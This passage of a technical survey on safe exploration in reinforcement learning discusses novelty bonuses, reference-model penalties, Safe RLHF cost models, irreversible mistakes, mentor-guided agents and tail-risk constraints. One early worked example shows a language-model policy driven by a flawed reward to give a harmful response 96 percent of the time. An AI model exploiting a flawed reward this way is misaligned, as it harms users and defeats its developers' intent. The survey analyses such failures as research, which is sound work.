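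Developers can also train directly for the best result among K responses, without a bonus. A correct response then counts for more if the others in its group are wrong. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) argue in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* that bonuses need careful tuning against the task reward. Their method beat an entropy-based method, an earlier algorithm with the same objective, and GRPO, but they did not compare it with any of the four bonuses above.

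### The reference-model penalty

None of these bonuses takes harm into account. The most common restriction on the policy in such training is a penalty for diverging from a reference model, π_ref, which is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. With a bonus, the objective is

R(π) + βB(π) − τ · KL(π, π_ref),

where τ is the weight of the penalty. The divergence KL is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the responses y that the trained model writes. If the bonus b(y) is held fixed, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

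π_ref(y) · exp((r(y) + βb(y)) / τ).

Suppose the reference model gives a harmful response 0.1 percent of the time, and a flawed reward assigns that response 1 point and all others 0. Without a bonus, the best policy gives the harmful response about 0.27 percent of the time when τ = 1 and 96 percent of the time when τ = 0.1. When τ = 0.1, a bonus of 0.3 points multiplies a response's probability relative to responses without a bonus by about 20.

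The penalty therefore discourages harmless changes as well as harmful ones. It sets no limit and rules out only responses that the reference model would never give. A small measured divergence provides some assurance. By a standard inequality, the share of harmful responses can exceed the reference model's share by at most √(KL/2), which is 10 percentage points for a divergence of 0.02. In the example with τ = 0.1, the divergence is 6.4, which is too large for the inequality to give any protection. The reference model may also be harmful itself, unlike a baseline policy π₀. DAPO drops the penalty, so *Count Counts* obtained its DAPO results without even this restriction.

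The penalty for diverging from the reference model can also cancel a bonus. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, studied training on human preferences, where a reward model learns from people's comparisons of responses. Some methods train the reward model with a bonus that favours higher values of the best achievable penalised reward. The reward model can increase this value by raising its scores for all responses to a question equally, which changes neither the comparisons nor the policy. Li and colleagues prove that, with the usual penalty, such a bonus leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. With several other measures of divergence, it draws the policy back towards the reference model. The bonus they propose instead favours responses that the reference model rarely gives, and it generally improved results.

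Language-model training also uses count-based and elliptical bonuses. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) proves that if the reward is linear in known features, regret over T rounds grows at most as √T, up to logarithmic factors. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) computes an elliptical bonus from all past comparisons, whereas the bonus of Tuyls and colleagues does not retain past data.

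### A separate cost model

Limiting harm during training requires a way to measure it. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked people to rank pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to mark each response as safe or harmful across 14 categories. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the safety judgements, then used a Lagrange multiplier to balance the two while training the language model. After three rounds, human evaluators found the 7-billion-parameter model more helpful and less harmful.

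Ideally, every response would have a cost of at most 0, the cost model's boundary between safe and harmful. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning and limited the average cost instead. Harmless responses have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones. If 90 responses have a cost of −2 and ten have a cost of 10, the average is −0.8, which satisfies a limit of 0 even though one response in ten is harmful. Unlike the collision budget in the robot's room, this limit does not correspond to a particular rate of harmful responses. It also covers only the kinds of questions used in training and only harms the cost model detects.

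Later work has kept the basic design. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to models that also take images, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses the oscillation of multiplier methods. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and apply the constraint when it answers. They calculate one multiplier from a small set of examples and use it to choose among several finished responses. This method also limits the expected cost. They can also use the multiplier to guide the model token by token, but that version is only a heuristic.

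### Novelty and safety together

Little published work on language models combines a novelty bonus with an explicit safety constraint. The closest is *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which requires every policy that runs during training to meet all harmlessness constraints. Its algorithm explores by making small changes to the model and asking people to compare the results, rather than by rewarding novelty. The paper proves that, with high probability, these changed models also meet the constraints.

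Developers could add a bonus to the objective of Safe RLHF, but as in the robot's room, a larger bonus would allow more harm before the multiplier took effect. A harder problem is that the cost model was trained on responses that people have judged, and it may be less accurate on the unfamiliar responses that the bonus favours. OptPess-LP addresses this by adding its uncertainty to the cost as well as the reward. An elliptical bonus on hidden states could be added to both in the same way, but its matrix would then have to include the responses that people have judged for safety, not just those in the current group.

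## Dangers that a constraint does not cover

A safety budget limits only the expected total of a cost that someone has defined. Most guarantees so far also assume that the agent is reset after each episode. A robot can therefore stay within its budget and still get permanently stuck, cause harm that the defined cost leaves out, or run a small risk of a very large loss.

### Irreversible mistakes

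Suppose one door in the room, which the robot has never opened, leads to a drop that the robot cannot climb back up. The robot earns 0.9 points per step at its dock, could earn at most 1 per step anywhere, and earns nothing at the bottom of the drop. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying at the dock is worth 90 points before bonuses. MBIE-EB gives the untried door the maximum value, 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. With β = 1, the bonus for staying at the dock falls below 0.1 per step after 100 steps there, which is too little to make up the 10-point difference, so the robot goes through the door.

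The robot learns from one visit that the door is a bad choice, but it cannot go back and choose again. If the door leads either to a drop or to a place that gives 1 point per step, opening it is worth the risk only when the chance of a drop is below 10 percent. The exploration bonus does not depend on that chance. A limit on collisions does not help either, because a soft landing does not count as a collision.

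An environment is *ergodic* if the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. Resets between episodes also make this possible.

Bonuses based on epistemic uncertainty have the same weakness. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) used a grid with lava that ended the episode and ice that made the agent slip at random. An agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most states but often died, because it kept trying to predict the ice and slid into the lava. An agent rewarded only for control over its next state never left the start. Adding the two rewards gave more discoveries per death, although the benefit was smaller when the agent had to learn its own representation from images.

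### Requiring a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, keep the exploration bonus in the objective and constrain the agent's ability to return:

maximise R(π) + βB(π) subject to P(return) ≥ q.

P(return) is the probability that the robot can get home if someone recalls it at a random time and it switches to a return policy. It accounts for both chance and the robot's uncertainty about the environment's rules. The method works with any exploration bonus.

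The robot has to choose its return policy without knowing which rules are true. Suppose two passages lead out of a cellar, one to the dock and one into a pit, and the robot cannot tell which is which. A way back certainly exists, but the robot has only a 50 percent chance of taking it. Planning with average rules can also mislead the robot. Suppose a door either always opens or always jams, with equal probability. In the average model it opens on half of all attempts, so the robot expects to get through eventually, even though the door may never open.

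Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any policy meets the constraint is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. They therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to check. It combines the average rules with a penalty for each uncertain move. The algorithm first finds the best return policy, then solves a CMDP for the exploring policy. In one example, a single unseen square would block the way back at one of its five possible heights. The true risk of getting stuck is 20 percent, but the stricter condition treats it as 40 percent.

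They tested the method on a simulated rover in an area of Mars measuring two kilometres by one. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees. After 15,000 steps, they measured how much it had reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, as a fall in entropy:

| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
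| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, so even the strictest of these constraints more than doubled what the rover learned. A constraint of 0.98 based on average rules did as badly as no constraint. Requiring certainty that the rover could return ruled out all exploration, while a constraint of 0.70 allows up to a 30 percent chance of losing the rover.

Turchetta and colleagues later built the same idea, a guaranteed way back, into SafeMDP. This guarantee protects the robot but not its surroundings, since a robot that has smashed a cabinet can still drive back.

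### Curiosity and destruction

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines agents that must eventually act well in every environment. The environments have no resets and need not have a finite set of states or fixed rules. The only requirement is that a computer can calculate the probabilities to any desired precision. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and so does the value of a policy, which is a weighted average of its future rewards.

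An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment, the gap between its policy's value and the best value achievable from its current situation shrinks to zero with probability 1. This is a weaker requirement than low regret, because a robot at the bottom of the drop can meet it by doing as well as possible there. For a *weakly* asymptotically optimal agent, only the average of this gap over time has to shrink to zero.

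The theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, which Cohen and colleagues call No Heaven: with probability 1, the value of the agent's situation does not keep coming arbitrarily close to 1, the maximum. Under this assumption, if the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible.

An event stays accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which following a fixed computable policy for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with probability at least ε, where ε is fixed. For weakly optimal agents, the conclusion is slightly weaker, namely that either the event happens or such situations stop making up a positive share of the agent's time. Applied to the agent's own destruction, the theorem means that the agent ends up either destroyed or with no recurring opportunity to destroy itself,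 which Cohen and colleagues call being incapacitated.

The proof shows that the agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose it presses a dangerous button five times and then never again. Another computable environment matches the true one until the sixth press, then gives the maximum reward forever. Because the agent never presses a sixth time, it sees the same data in both environments and behaves the same way in both. In the second environment, a value of 1 remains available while the agent's own value stays below that, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal. The same argument applies after any number of presses. If each press has at least a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving is at most 37 percent after 100 presses and less than 1 percent after 500.

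The theorem puts no limit on how long destruction takes, so it could take longer than anyone plans to run the agent. Incapacitation may also be harmless, as it is for a chess program that could never destroy itself. The theorem does not apply directly to MBIE-EB or UCBVI, because their performance guarantees hold only in finite environments with fixed rules. Cohen and colleagues name three existing agents that it covers, two of which explore to gain information.

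### Prior knowledge or a mentor

The theory of safe exploration avoids this result by not requiring the agent to be optimal in every environment. OptPess-LP starts with a safe baseline policy, and SafeOpt needs a limit on how fast cost can change. Both look for the best policy they can certify as safe under their assumptions, so they may never try some actions, even if those actions lead to the maximum reward. Their safety depends on those assumptions being true.

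An agent that makes the best use of its prior beliefs may also stop exploring. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of ½, while another gives 0 but may switch permanently to 1 at some unknown time. If the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets 0, it believes the chance that the action will ever give 1 is only 1 in 103, which is too low to justify trying again. The agent is not asymptotically optimal, but this caution could save it if the environment contained a dangerous button.

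Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. It sometimes lets a mentor choose its actions, and is more likely to do so when it expects to gain more information by watching. Otherwise it maximises expected reward under its current beliefs. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of handing over control falls to zero and that Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's. The proof requires that the agent's prior allows for the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that the agent has only a finite amount of information to gain.

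An approximate version of Mentee ran on a 10-by-10 grid with permanent traps. Its mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee collected more reward than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, and it handed control to the mentor on about 7 percent of steps. Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but the agent can still destroy itself when it acts on a mistaken belief.

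Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove a guarantee that covers the learning period as well. Their agent asks the mentor whenever its situation is too far from those in which the mentor has already shown it the action it plans to take. They measure regret against a mentor that starts in the same place, so a robot at the bottom of the drop is charged for every step it spends there. With D state variables, both regret and the number of questions grow roughly as

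T^((2D+1)/(2D+2))

over T steps. For a million steps this is about 32,000 with one variable and 534,000 with ten, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the second case the agent might ask for help on more than half of its steps.

The guarantee also assumes that actions that are safe in one situation are nearly as safe in similar ones, and that the agent can measure similarity perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare their result with a 2019 theorem by Kosoy, which shows that in finite environments the agent can become optimal even with a mediocre mentor, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

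### Costs nobody specified

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warns that exploration with a coherent plan could do more harm than random actions. For example, if the last correct button in the 20-tile corridor flooded the building instead of giving a prize, a robot that pressed buttons at random would cause a flood about once in a million episodes, while a robot with a count-based bonus would cause one by the 21st.

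Designers can sometimes program the agent to avoid known dangers, as when a robot helicopter automatically climbs if it gets too close to the ground. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* argues that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but is unlikely to work for an agent that runs a power grid. In an example from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), someone who asks a robot to move a box also expects it not to break a vase, scratch the furniture or bump into people. An objective that covers only moving the box does not penalize the robot for any of these.

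Pessimism about cost does not protect against harms that the cost function omits. Suppose the cost function records only collisions with a glass cabinet, and a robot knocks over a vase on each of 59 trips along a new route. Because no collisions are recorded, the algorithm certifies with 95 percent confidence that the route's cost is below 0.05. The exploration bonus can also reward the robot for breaking a vase, if the broken vase counts as a new state.

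Researchers have therefore tried to learn the missing costs from people. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, use safe demonstrations in which the agent sees the rewards but not the costs. Their method has to balance staying close to the demonstrations against seeking higher rewards through steps that may be unsafe. If the experts never enter an alcove, the demonstrations don't show whether it is dangerous or merely useless, and a novelty bonus sends the robot there. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use exploration to infer the constraints, so the agent has to start exploring before it knows them. One of their two algorithms also restricts the exploring policy.

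People can also compare or label the agent's behaviour. The method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) learns both the cost function and the budget from preferences. The agent in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) receives only a signal that something was dangerous and turns its experience into written rules. After one round, it had learned that some cells were dangerous to enter from the north but safe from the west. People can check these rules, but the agent learns nothing about a harm that never triggers the signal.

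Relying on human judgement also takes a lot of people's time. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a bound on the number of yes-or-no judgements needed to come within ε of the best permitted policy. The part that does not depend on the size of the policy grows as 1/ε⁸, which is 100 million for ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. An agent could ask only about risky actions, but it would first have to recognise them.

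### Average cost and rare catastrophes

Even a complete cost function can permit a disaster if the constraint applies only to the average. Suppose the designers decide that a fire is as bad as 1,000 collisions and keep the budget at 0.05. A policy that causes no collisions but has a 1 in 20,000 chance of starting a fire in each episode meets this budget exactly. Over a million episodes, it would start about 50 fires.

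To show with 95 percent confidence that the risk of a fire is no higher than 1 in 20,000 per episode, the robot would need about 60,000 episodes without a fire. If it assumed that an untried route would always cause a fire, as in the rule for mixing in the baseline, it could take that route in only one episode out of 20,000 to keep the risk that low.

Other constraints look at more than the average. The table compares three policies with a cost limit of 25. Policy B comes from Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*:

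| Policy | Cost per episode | Average cost | Average of the worst 10% | Chance of exceeding 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 100 in one episode out of 10, otherwise 0 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| C | 10,000 in one episode out of 1,000, otherwise 0 | 10 | 100 | 0.1% |

All three policies satisfy a limit of 25 on the average loss. Only A satisfies the same limit on the worst 10 percent of episodes, but B and C violate it equally. If the designers instead allow a 1 percent chance of exceeding 25, C satisfies the constraint even though it has the largest possible loss. A constraint on the worst 1 percent of episodes would rank C below B, because the average loss in those episodes is 1,000 for C and 100 for B.

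A constraint on states can require the agent to stay out of danger for the whole episode with high probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a suitable limit on expected cost can guarantee this, although the two constraints are not equivalent. As Wachi and colleagues explain, the probability of ever entering a dangerous state is at most the expected number of steps spent in one. But limiting that number can be too strict. A robot that spends ten steps in a danger zone in 1 percent of episodes exceeds a limit of 0.05 because it averages 0.1 dangerous steps per episode, even though 99 percent of its episodes are safe.

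Tetteh and Fleming measured the worst 10 percent of episodes for policies trained with five standard algorithms on navigation tasks. The average cost of these episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget of 25. Most of the policies also exceeded the budget when averaged over all episodes, so checking the average cost would have been enough to detect the violation. On one task, however, constrained policy optimization had an average cost of 19, within the budget, while its worst episodes averaged 139.

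Stricter constraints did not fix this. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stricter constraint on navigation tasks with many hazards, and reward fell towards zero before the worst episodes came within the budget. On running tasks with a speed limit, several methods controlled the worst episodes and still earned high rewards. One of these methods combined a penalty on the worst outcomes with optimistic exploration adapted from McCarthy and colleagues. On two of the running tasks it stayed safe without the optimistic exploration, and on one of those two it earned more reward without it.

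Most of these results come from three training runs or fewer, with 100 test episodes per run. That is enough to detect a policy like B, but C would complete 100 episodes with no costly ones about nine times out of ten.
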